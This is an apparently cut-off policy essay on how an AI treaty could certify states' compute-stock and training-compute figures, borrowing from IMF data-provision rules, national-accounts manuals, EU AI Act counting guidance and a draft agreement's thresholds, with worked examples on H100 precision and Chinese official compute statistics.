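# Certifying AI compute statistics for a treaty: what can be borrowed from the IMF's data standards and surveillance

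## The IMF's ways of checking national statistics, and the AI figures that need checking

A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could scale each state's duties to its computing power. A state with few AI chips might only have to file an annual report. If its computing power, or the ability of the AI systems its companies build, passed a set level, the state would take on heavier duties, such as admitting inspectors or seeking approval before large projects. A rule that automatically changes a state's obligations when a figure passes a threshold is a trigger. It works only if somebody supplies the figure and the other parties believe it.

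Suppose the threshold is one million AI chips of a standard type and a ministry reports 960,000, leaving out 80,000 chips that a foreign cloud company runs on the national territory. A reviewer who counts those chips gets 1,040,000, which changes the state's obligations even though nobody has installed any more chips. The state's legal status depends on the count, so whoever vouches for the count holds part of the power to reclassify the state. Certification here means a formal statement that a figure is fit for a stated treaty purpose, made by a body other than the one that compiled the figure.

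Economics offers a partial precedent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has for decades assessed national statistics that it does not compile.

### The IMF and its four mechanisms

Forty-four countries founded the IMF in 1944, and it now has 191 members. It monitors their economies, advises and trains their officials, and can lend about $1 trillion to members in financial difficulty. Formal power lies with a Board of Governors, to which each member usually appoints its finance minister or central bank governor. Member countries, individually or in groups, elect the 25 directors of the Executive Board, which oversees the IMF's daily work. The Managing Director heads the staff and chairs the Executive Board.

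The IMF cannot advise a country, or judge whether to lend to it, without knowing its inflation, debt and foreign reserves. Those numbers come from the country's own statistical office, central bank and finance ministry. The IMF says it employs about 3,100 people, roughly sixteen for each member country, far too few to compile national accounts for the world. It has instead developed several ways of obtaining figures from governments and assessing them.

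The IMF's best-known check is the Article IV consultation, a usually yearly review of one member country. According to the IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022), staff discuss the economy with the country's authorities and write a report, the Executive Board considers the report, and the IMF then publishes it unless the member objects. Members must take part but need not follow the advice, as *IMF surveillance*, an account by the watchdog group Bretton Woods Project, notes. The report also includes a data adequacy assessment, which grades the member's data from A, adequate for surveillance (the IMF's regular monitoring of economies and policies), to D, where shortcomings significantly hamper surveillance.

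The Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) covers how countries publish economic data. According to the IMF's *Enhanced General Data Dissemination System*, it dates from 1996, after the financial crises of the mid-1990s had revealed gaps in the available data, and it serves countries that have or want access to international capital markets. Subscription is voluntary. Subscribers commit to publishing listed data at set frequencies and by set deadlines, along with metadata that describe how they define, collect and revise each statistic.

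The IMF assesses the methods behind a statistic with the Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF), a structure for comparing a country's practices with the best international ones. According to an IMF factsheet, the assessor starts with certain prerequisites and then assesses five dimensions of quality: assurances of integrity, methodological soundness, accuracy and reliability, serviceability, and accessibility.

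Article VIII, Section 5 of the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, obliges members to supply data, and the IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024) treats inaccurate data as a failure to supply them. The Managing Director reports a suspected breach to the Executive Board, which rules on it. If the Board finds a breach and the member does not correct it, the Board can issue a declaration of censure, a formal reprimand, as it did to Argentina. After that, the member can lose its access to the IMF's general resources, then its voting rights and finally its membership.

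### Compute and capability figures

The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes two meanings of "compute" in AI policy. It can mean hardware, above all the specialised chips in data centres, or the amount of calculation that goes into a task. Engineers count calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. The article likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

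Two national figures follow from the two meanings. Compute stock is the total AI computing capacity located in, or controlled from, a state at a given date. Training compute is the number of FLOP that a developer spends on training one AI model, that is, on adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. An economist would recognise the difference between foreign reserves, which a central bank holds on a certain day, and output, which accumulates over a period. The link between the two is simple in principle:

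training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training

If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. They could use all of it to train one model, divide it among ten smaller models, or train nothing and answer users' questions. A company can also rent chips abroad, so its home state can have a model with high training compute but hardly any compute stock. A certified figure for compute stock is therefore weak evidence of training compute, and vice versa, so a treaty has to specify which one it covers.

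A capability figure is a number that summarises what an AI system can do. It is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. The Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Another capability figure is the task time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes at a given success rate.

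Treaty drafts mostly rely on compute, although capability is closer to what a treaty is meant to control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above some level of training compute, with suggested values from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The reasons for using compute are largely practical. Chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect them and suppliers can withhold them. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and cloud companies already log chip-hours to bill customers, so there are records to check later. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

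The thresholds in these drafts apply to models. A trigger that applies to a state needs a national statistic, such as a total across all the data centres in its territory or the highest value among all the models its developers have trained. Either statistic raises the usual questions about coverage and definition, so the IMF's experience seems relevant here.

Compute tracks capability only loosely. As training compute grows, a model's average prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, under which a nearly correct sum counts as a failure.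 The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, and for treaty purposes that seems right.

Efficiency gains further weaken the link between compute and capability. The article cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. At that pace, a developer could reach the same performance three years later with a sixteenth of the compute. Refinements after the main training run can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase. Some specialised biological models need very little compute. For these reasons, the article recommends using a compute threshold to filter systems for closer scrutiny. Even if a certifier gets the compute figure exactly right, the treaty could still miss a dangerous system.

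Capability figures would avoid that gap if anyone could certify them. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a benchmark score, test questions can leak into the training data, and a developer with a reason to score low can train a model to do so. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, stated that evaluations could not yet provide "certification" in the sense of confident assurance that a system is safe (quoted in Scholefield and colleagues). Certifying a score is a narrower task than certifying safety, but the same weaknesses affect it.

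### Compiling, publishing, assessing and ruling

When people say that the IMF "checks" a country's numbers, the word covers several different acts. For a national total of compute stock, officials compile the figure by collecting returns from data-centre operators and adding them up. They publish it by putting it where the other parties can read it, preferably on a date known in advance. An assessor of method would ask how the officials found the operators, how they converted older chips into the standard unit, and what they did about operators who never replied. Ruling that the total is true means declaring that the state had that much capacity on that date.

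Success in one of these acts does not guarantee success in the others. A ministry can publish an invented total on time. A sound method produces a false total if one large operator lies, and an assessor who checks only the method may never notice. The table shows how the IMF's mechanisms relate to the four acts.

| IMF mechanism | Compiling the figure | Publishing it | Assessing how it was made | Ruling that it is true |
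|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article IV consultation | Member | IMF prints data in the staff report, unless the member objects to publication | In part: staff judge whether the data suffice for their own analysis | No |
| SDDS | Member | Member, to set frequencies and deadlines | No: the member describes its own methods | No |
| DQAF | Member | No, though the assessor looks at public access | Yes, against best international practice | No |
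| Article VIII, Section 5 | Member | No: a member may submit data in confidence | Only as far as a suspected breach requires | Only in the negative: the Board can find that a member breached its duty by supplying inaccurate data |

The column on compiling hardly varies, by the IMF's design. Its guidance to staff, *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), states that members are obliged to provide the data and that staff "should not be the source of the data". Staff may help the authorities estimate a required figure only where the member lacks the capacity to produce it. Staff may still make estimates for their own analysis, provided they label them.

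The same guidance separates the A to D grade from two other judgements about data. The grade does not measure whether a member has met its legal duty, since a member can provide everything the law requires and still leave staff with too little data for their work. Nor does it measure statistical good practice, which the DQAF covers. In one of the IMF's examples, a country last updated the base year of its national accounts more than ten years ago, although good practice calls for an update every five to ten years. Staff may still find the data broadly adequate for surveillance if the structure of the economy has barely changed, but they might give a lower grade if the economy is changing fast.

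The IMF's *Dissemination Standards Bulletin Board*, the website that accompanies the SDDS, carries metadata that the subscribing members themselves submit. A country's description of its methods there is the country's own claim, though publication under the IMF's name can make it look as if the IMF had confirmed it.

The last column is the emptiest because none of the four mechanisms ends in a declaration that a particular number is true. When the Executive Board takes up a case under Article VIII, Section 5, it decides whether a member has broken its duty, and an inaccurate figure is not enough to establish that. Under the capacity defence, a member that is unable to supply data, or better data, is not in breach, and the IMF's rules give it the benefit of any doubt about its ability. An inaccurate figure can therefore stand for years without any breach, so the lack of a Board finding does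 not show that a figure is accurate.

The IMF's A grade is the closest thing to certification, because it ties a judgement about data to a stated purpose. It is still far from what a treaty would need, because the overall grade covers a country's economic statistics as a whole, the purpose is the IMF staff's own analysis, and the grade does not change a member's legal obligations. A treaty certifier would have to certify a single number, knowing that this might impose new duties on a government that did not want them.

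### The institutions that AI treaty proposals have taken as models

Writers on AI treaties have mostly looked to arms control. Scholefield and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a relevant example for proposals that would create a new international body. They also note that some authors favour a framework convention like the UN climate treaty of the 1990s, with general commitments first and detailed protocols later. Robert Trager and others propose an International AI Organisation and cite the bodies that manage internet names and those that set industrial standards as possible models. Of these proposals, theirs uses certification most directly. The organisation would certify that a state's regulation of AI, rather than a statistic, complies with international standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products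 with uncertified ones.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) looks for lessons in the arms control record as a whole, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. The paper presents this as strong precedent for an international inspectorate. The contrast with bilateral treaties is large, but 47.4% is less than half, and the analysis grew out of a two-day research event.

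They propose a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with lessons from the body that monitors nuclear tests through a worldwide network of stations. It would monitor power-grid data, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and send inspectors to suspicious sites. Some inspections would start automatically when compute data showed an anomaly, because states have historically been reluctant to demand an inspection of a country backed by a great power. Such a rule would trigger an inspection without changing the state's obligations, so the underlying figure could be much less reliable than one used for a treaty trigger.

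Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not mention the IMF, and how far its methods would carry over to compute has to be inferred from its rules and record. Inspection and the IMF's methods seem to have complementary strengths. An inspector can enter a data centre and count the chips, which gives direct evidence of whether a declaration is true, and the IMF's mechanisms are weakest at checking this. But a national total can be wrong even if every inspected building matches its declaration, because the ministry may have missed a building or counted shared capacity twice. Finding that sort of error is closer to the work of people who assess national accounts.

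## Defining the compute figure a state must declare

National accountants can spot a missing building because they have agreed on which buildings belong in the total. The main manual setting out these rules is the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, the European Commission and the OECD issue jointly. It defines gross domestic product (GDP) and the accounts around it. The IMF's balance of payments manual does the same for cross-border trade, investment and lending, and the two manuals share their central definitions.

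Much of the SNA consists of rulings on awkward cases. Potatoes that a farmer grows and eats himself count toward GDP, but a parent's work cooking them for the family does not. A company belongs to the economy where it has its main economic interest, which in practice usually means a presence of at least a year. An embassy or a military base abroad belongs to the economy of the country that runs it.

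The manuals also govern revisions. The SNA's 2008 edition began to treat spending on research and on weapons systems as investment. Adopting it raised measured GDP by a few per cent in many rich countries, though actual production had not changed. Statisticians recalculated earlier years on the new basis so that growth rates remained comparable over time. Some countries adopt a new edition many years late, so figures from different countries are never perfectly comparable, but a reviewer can at least point to the rule that a country has not followed.

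Governments have not agreed on such a manual for compute. A certifier vouching for a state's "national compute" today would first have to decide what the phrase means, and would in effect be setting the treaty's terms.

### The same chips at different precisions

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. The chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, and AI training tolerates considerable imprecision. Nvidia's data sheet for the most powerful version of the H100 gives the following peak speeds, where a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18.

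| Precision | One H100 (teraFLOP/s) | 100,000 H100s (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 6.7 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 98.9 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 197.9 |

Speed doubles from 16 to 8 bits, as expected, but it rises fifteenfold from 32 to 16 bits because the 32-bit figure is for the chip's general-purpose circuits, while the others are for special circuits that multiply grids of numbers, which is most of what AI training involves. The data sheet also gives speeds "with sparsity", which are twice as high but apply only if the chip can skip zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. On that basis, the 8-bit total is almost 400 exaFLOP/s. If a treaty set its threshold at 100 exaFLOP/s without specifying the precision, this state could honestly report a figure far below, just below or well above the threshold.

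One remedy is to count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, without sparsity, or 15,824 when teraFLOP/s are multiplied by the number of bits. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft agreement that would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities.

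Multiplying speed by the number of bits means that the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit figures hardly matters for an H100, which scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. At 32 bits it scores only 2,144, so a manual would also have to state that a chip's highest score counts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the unit leaves out other properties that matter for AI, such as memory, but they consider speed the most important.

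A stock figure can be based on peak speed or achieved speed, which differ because no chip runs at its peak for long. Wang Yue of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has pointed out that identical hardware delivers very different amounts of useful computing, depending on how well the operators split up the work, manage network congestion and recover from faults (United Daily News, 2026, *Only Seven Provinces Exceed 75% Rack Occupancy*). A stock figure based on achieved speed would therefore fall whenever operators did these things less well, even if the hardware stayed the same. Peak speed seems the better basis for a stock, because anyone who knows the chip can look it up, while achieved speed matters for training compute.

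### Where the chips are and who controls them

Suppose state A has 500,000 H100-equivalents on its territory. A foreign cloud company owns 200,000 of them, and A's companies own another 150,000 abroad. A's stock is 500,000 if counted by location and 450,000 if counted by ownership. If the treaty counts everything located in A or controlled from it, the stock is 650,000, and adding up such figures for all states would count many chips twice.

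Economists have the same problem with foreign-owned factories and use two measures. GDP covers production on the territory, and gross national income covers what residents earn, wherever they earn it. The two differ widely in Ireland, which hosts many foreign multinationals. A compute manual could likewise define two totals, provided the treaty states which one its threshold refers to.

Rented chips could also count towards the tenant's state. Under the SNA, a leased asset stays on the owner's books unless the lease passes most of the risks and benefits to the user, in which case it moves to the user's books. Most cloud contracts resemble the ordinary lease, where the asset stays with the owner. An exclusive contract for a whole data centre over most of its chips' working life looks more like a lease that moves the chips to the tenant's books.

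Location is probably the best basis for the main figure, because a government can compel operators on its own territory to answer and inspectors can visit the chips. But a state could stay under the threshold by having its developers rent abroad, so the declaration would need a separate line for chips that residents own or rent elsewhere. The certifier could then compare that line with the host country's figure for foreign tenants.

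Governments will want to leave out military sites. If the manual lets them, a state near the threshold can lower its declared total by transferring a data centre to its defence ministry, without switching anything off. A compromise might be to include military chips in a single total, without a breakdown or locations. The rules would then cover those chips, but the certifier would have a figure that nobody outside the armed forces had examined.

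A stock measures capacity, so idle chips count, and boxed chips in a warehouse should too. Retired chips are harder to classify because the ledger entry is the same whether or not a chip works. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the agreement's technical body has certified their destruction. This rule overstates the computing a state can use, but it removes the incentive to write off working chips as scrap.

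Their draft also specifies which chips to include. Many ordinary processors can run AI software slowly, and Scher and colleagues find no clear line between AI chips and the rest, so they set a minimum size for clusters instead. Chips in one place, or linked closely enough to work together, form a covered cluster if their capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) or if their combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. A sum over all covered clusters would therefore miss capacity spread across smaller groups.

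Each party would have 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. This is much better for certification than a total in exaFLOP/s, which cannot be converted back into a list of chips. A certifier with chip types and counts can calculate the total at any numerical precision, and can recalculate past years when the manual changes.

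### From a stock of chips to one training run

The formula for training compute needs the speed that the chips sustain, which is their peak speed multiplied by a utilisation rate. If all 100,000 H100s work on one model for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the result is:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The number of chips and the length of the run are matters of record, but the utilisation rate is usually the least certain input. The same run comes to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 25% utilisation and 3.5 × 10^26 at 45%, and both rates are plausible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives 20 to 60% as typical for large models. Across that range, the highest compute figure is three times the lowest.

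A developer can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the run above. This method does not require a utilisation rate, but it does require the parameter and token counts, which companies often keep secret, and it must be adjusted for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

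Erben and colleagues recommend making both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower value. For estimates of 2.0 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^26, the harmonic mean is 2.33 × 10^26 and the ordinary average is 2.4 × 10^26. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, based on data from the research organisation Epoch AI, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and the gap varied widely between pairs. Epoch AI works largely from published information, so a developer with full logs should get estimates that agree more closely.

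### How the European Union counts training compute

The EU already attaches legal duties to a compute figure, though for companies rather than states. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2025) explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The 90-day run above would pass the threshold on its fourth day.

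In an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) lets developers count compute by the hardware method, the model-based method or any other, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers often have to estimate compute before training finishes.

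For a reported 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the permitted range is 1.9 to 3.5 × 10^26, almost the same as the range that utilisation rates of 25 to 45% produced. The margin seems realistic because it is about as wide as the uncertainty from utilisation alone. But it would be a problem for a state whose total was close to a trigger.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8 bits or 32. Its worked example takes a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, assumes 50% utilisation of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer who trained in 8-bit arithmetic would have to use the 8-bit peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s and, at the same utilisation, would report twice as much compute for the same chip-hours.

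The guidance's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, especially any that directly changed its parameters. That includes the main training, later fine-tuning and the training of any other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material produced by another AI system) if the public has no access to that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

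Developers may leave out safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory research whose only benefit was what the staff learned. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training, and of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. Excluding the parent could leave out a lot of compute, because a small model may get much of its ability from a parent that took a hundred times more compute to train.

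Erben and colleagues would instead count only computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training signals tailored to its current state. They recommend leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, to be fair between a company that makes such data and one that buys it. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission chose to count the computation used to generate such data.

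The choice between the two rules can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which crosses the threshold. Under the rule in the JRC study, the total is 8 × 10^24, which does not. If the developer published the data, the total under the Commission's rule would apparently also be 8 × 10^24, since that rule excludes compute for publicly accessible synthetic data.

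These exclusions would also make a national total hard to check. National accountants can check GDP because production, income and spending must in principle give the same total, but training compute has no second measure to compare it with. In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours, of which the 90-day run uses 216 million. The other 660 million could have gone into answering users' questions, excluded experiments, idle time or a second large model that nobody declared. To distinguish these, a manual would have to require operators to account for all their chip-hours, with training as one line among several. The SNA's supply-and-use tables, which trace each product from its source to its use, offer a model for this.

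### The thresholds in the November 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues would limit the compute used in each training run, with thresholds far lower than the EU's. They would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP, because many powerful models are already freely available and they want to prevent large improvements to them. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance notice that includes the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

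The ban would prohibit training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The 100,000 H100s in the example would reach the banned level in about eight hours.

The draft counts operations differently from the EU. A developer must calculate both the number of operations in the format used and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, then report the higher figure. For 8-bit training, this gives the same result as the Commission's rule. The definition does not specify how to convert 32-bit operations, but if each equals two 16-bit operations, a 32-bit run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP under the EU's rule counts as 1.2 × 10^24 under the draft and is illegal.

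Utilisation also affects how the limit on clusters relates to the limits on training. Scher and colleagues chose a cluster size of 16 H100-equivalents partly because illegal training on unmonitored chips would then be too slow to be practical. They estimate that such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is right if the chips run at their full 16-bit peak. At 35% utilisation it would take about three weeks, so the draft is somewhat stricter than this estimate implies.

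Definitions could change much faster than in economics. The SNA's last three editions date from 1993, 2008 and 2025, whereas under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold or the cluster size immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Definitions for AI hardware probably need to change about this quickly. But a redefinition could then change a state's legal position, and the manual would need a rule on whether old declarations have to be recalculated.

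### What governments already publish

China comes closest to an official statistic of compute stock. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported that the country had 2,592 exaFLOP/s of "intelligent computing power" (computing for AI) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year (IT Home, 2026, *China Has Built 5.254 Million 5G Base Stations*). That equals about 2.6 million H100s at 16-bit peak speed without sparsity, or 1.3 million if operators reported their chips' speeds with sparsity.

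The ministry does not always give the precision. The figures for March 2026 (1,882 exaFLOP/s) and June 2026 (2,185 exaFLOP/s) came with a note that they refer to 16-bit arithmetic. Older figures are hard to compare without such a note. In September 2024, the ministry's chief engineer put China's total computing power, for AI and everything else, at 246 exaFLOP/s (China Review News, 2024, *China's Total Computing Power Ranks Among the World's Largest*). Nine months later, AI computing power alone was reported as 788 exaFLOP/s (Huanqiu, 2025, *Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 788 EFLOPS*).

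It is hard to believe that AI computing capacity grew in nine months to three times the earlier total for all computing. A government plan, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, had aimed for a total of just over 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105, for AI. Either China had more than seven times its target for AI computing by the middle of that year, or the unit changed. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit figures would be large enough to explain most of the jump. The later figures seem to form one series, since 2,185 is 177% above 788 and the organisers of a 2026 computing conference reported exactly that growth rate. Under an SNA-style manual, the ministry would have had to announce any change of unit and publish figures for an overlapping year in both units.

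Definitions in related documents may reflect the older basis. A glossary by the Beijing Municipal Government describes computing power as covering both ordinary processors and graphics chips, and equates one exaFLOP/s with about 500,000 mainstream server processors. About 1,000 H100s provide as much at 16-bit speed. The glossary also defines a data centre's utilisation as the share of its racks in use, which is unrelated to the utilisation rate in the training formula. A certifier who confused the two could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

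The March 2026 figure was more than 6,000 times the combined speed of the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, according to *China's Latest AI Computing Figure Is Astonishing* by Chen, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, offered two explanations: China no longer submits details of its most advanced machines, and ratings for AI computing usually run higher than those for general computing. The Top500 ranks machines by the speed they achieve on a 64-bit test. An H100's 16-bit peak is about fifteen times its 64-bit peak, so the difference in precision still leaves a factor of about 400 to explain. Most of that must come from machines missing from the list, since an ordinary AI data centre has little reason to enter a supercomputer ranking.

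It is less clear how the ministry compiles its total. In April 2026 a vice-minister said that the ministry would extend automated monitoring to all computing resources (Huang, 2026, *Ministry Studies Coordination of Computing and Electricity*). Some of the total presumably still comes from operators' reports or from estimates. A national platform that assigns identifiers to computing resources had gathered 362 exaFLOP/s by the end of September 2026 (United Daily News, 2026, *Mainland Computing Industry Grows Rapidly*). If both figures use the same numerical precision, that is 14% of the official total.

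An outside estimate gives the ministry's figure only limited support. The market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 exaFLOP/s for China in 2026, according to the Global Times article *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That is very close to the ministry's figure, but the projected growth of 87.9% is well below the official rate, so the similar levels may be a coincidence.

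The Chinese series also shows how quickly a declaration would go out of date. The total rose by 19% between June and September 2026, so a state growing at that pace would understate its stock by about a sixth if it declared its June figure in September. A rich country's GDP rarely moves that much in five years. A compute manual would have to set a reference date for every state and a short delay for reporting.

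Elsewhere, few official statistics measure chips. EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use, among other things, but exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection. US federal estimates for data centres also concern electricity. The OECD has worked on counting each country's cloud regions that offer AI chips for rent, which shows where the chips are available but not how many there are.

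Electricity data could still help a certifier set an upper limit on how much compute a site can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts at full load, before servers and cooling. A site with a 20-megawatt connection cannot run that many at full speed. Electricity data is weaker evidence of how much compute a site actually has, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and a large data centre may contain few AI chips.

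## Obliging states to hand over accurate figures

A state close to a compute threshold has little reason to count its chips carefully, so a treaty cannot rely on whatever figures governments choose to publish. The IMF instead places a legal duty on every member through Article VIII, Section 5, which has three clauses.

Clause (a) lets the IMF require any information it "deems necessary for its activities". The clause lists twelve kinds of national data as the minimum, including official holdings of gold and foreign exchange, exports and imports, national income, price indices and exchange rates. Under clause (b), the IMF must consider members' "varying ability" to supply data, and members need not give so much detail that they disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. They must still supply data "in as detailed and accurate a manner as is practicable" and, so far as possible, avoid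 "mere estimates". Clause (c) lets the IMF obtain further information by agreement.

The IMF's staff guidance of December 2025 interprets the accuracy duty as requiring a member to give the most accurate number it can, using all the information it has, and to send provisional data until final data are ready. This standard would be useful for compute stock. A ministry whose customs records showed 100,000 more chips than operators had reported could not simply send the total of the operators' returns. The standard suits training compute less well because uncertainty about utilisation makes almost every figure an estimate. A treaty would have to require the best estimate and a margin of error, much as the EU does for companies.

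### A list that can change

The minimum list in the Articles is hard to change. It still includes gold production and each country's gold trade, which the IMF considers outdated. According to the IMF's 2024 review, removing them would take an amendment approved by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The IMF has not changed the list and takes no action against members that omit these items.

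Adding items is easier because the Executive Board can do it by decision. In 2004 it added twelve categories, including the money supply, the central bank's balance sheet, government revenue and spending, and external debt. In 2024 it added fifteen more, covering government debt in greater detail, central banks' interventions in currency markets, and the health of banks and other lenders. Members got roughly one to three years to prepare. For instance, they had to report total government debt from 2025 but do not have to break it down by type of creditor until 2027.

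A compute treaty could divide its rules in the same way. The treaty would contain the general power to demand data, and a decision of its governing body would list the chips and units. If the treaty's main text named the H100, that entry would soon be outdated, as gold production is in the IMF's Articles. The governing body would have to update its list far more often than the IMF does. Twenty years passed between the IMF's two decisions, and its *Article VIII, Section 5 Furnishing of Information* records that the directors expect the next review in "5 years or later".

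Five of the new items apply only to IMF members whose financial sectors are large or connected enough to endanger others. This seems a good model for compute, since states with few chips could file a single total and states with many could file a full register. But a member that newly joins this group has three years before four of the five items apply to it. A compute stock growing at China's recent rate of 146% a year would be about fifteen times larger by then.

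The 2024 additions also mostly made compulsory the figures that members were already supplying. About 80 to 95% of members already supplied most of the bank indicators, and about 70% supplied total government debt. The staff had also proposed compulsory figures on the debts and profits of state-owned companies, but dropped the idea after some directors doubted that their countries could collect them. Hardly any government publishes a chip count, so a compute treaty would have little existing reporting to build on. The states with the most chips would probably also have a strong say in which figures were compulsory.

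### Agreeing on definitions and channels

The IMF uses "understandings" to specify the method, scope, frequency and permitted delay for the listed items. General understandings are the defaults, which the IMF takes from international manuals and accepted practice. GDP, for example, is due every quarter within three months, and consumer prices every month within one month. IMF staff can also agree a specific understanding with one member, which might let it use an older manual or report later. If a specific understanding is less demanding than the default, staff must justify it by the member's capacity or circumstances. Staff have until the end of 2026 to write down the existing specific understandings, some of which rest only on long practice.

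A member that reports in line with its understandings is not at risk of a finding of breach. That is sensible when economists analyse the figures, because they can allow for an unusual definition, but it would be dangerous if crossing a threshold triggered legal obligations. The state in the earlier example had 500,000 H100-equivalents by location and 450,000 by ownership. If the threshold were 480,000, a quiet agreement between officials about which basis to use would decide the state's obligations. A compute treaty could still allow specific understandings about deadlines or sources, but it should fix the definitions for everyone and publish any exceptions.

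The IMF accepts data through four channels:

- directly to its staff, which is the normal route;
- by publication, if the staff have agreed to this and can access the data;
- directly to the Executive Board, which is rare and which the staff discourage because they could not use the data in their analysis;
- through an official international body to which the member belongs, such as Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

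Even if IMF staff can find a country's data on a commercial service such as Bloomberg, the government must still publish or supply the data to meet its duty. The same rule would suit compute. A chip maker's sales records or a research group's estimates could help the certifier check a declaration, but the state should have to make the declaration itself so that someone is answerable if the number is wrong.

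### When a state says it cannot count

Neither the Articles nor the Board's decisions contain criteria for the capacity defence, and the background paper to the IMF's 2024 review acknowledges that a member's capacity is not always easy to judge. A member has no defence if it admits that it has the data and refuses to hand them over, but it clearly has one if a natural disaster has destroyed its infrastructure. In between, the IMF considers how complex the data are and how developed the country is, and gives the member the benefit of any doubt. A member cannot rely on the defence indefinitely, because it must work to improve its statistics, often with the IMF's help.

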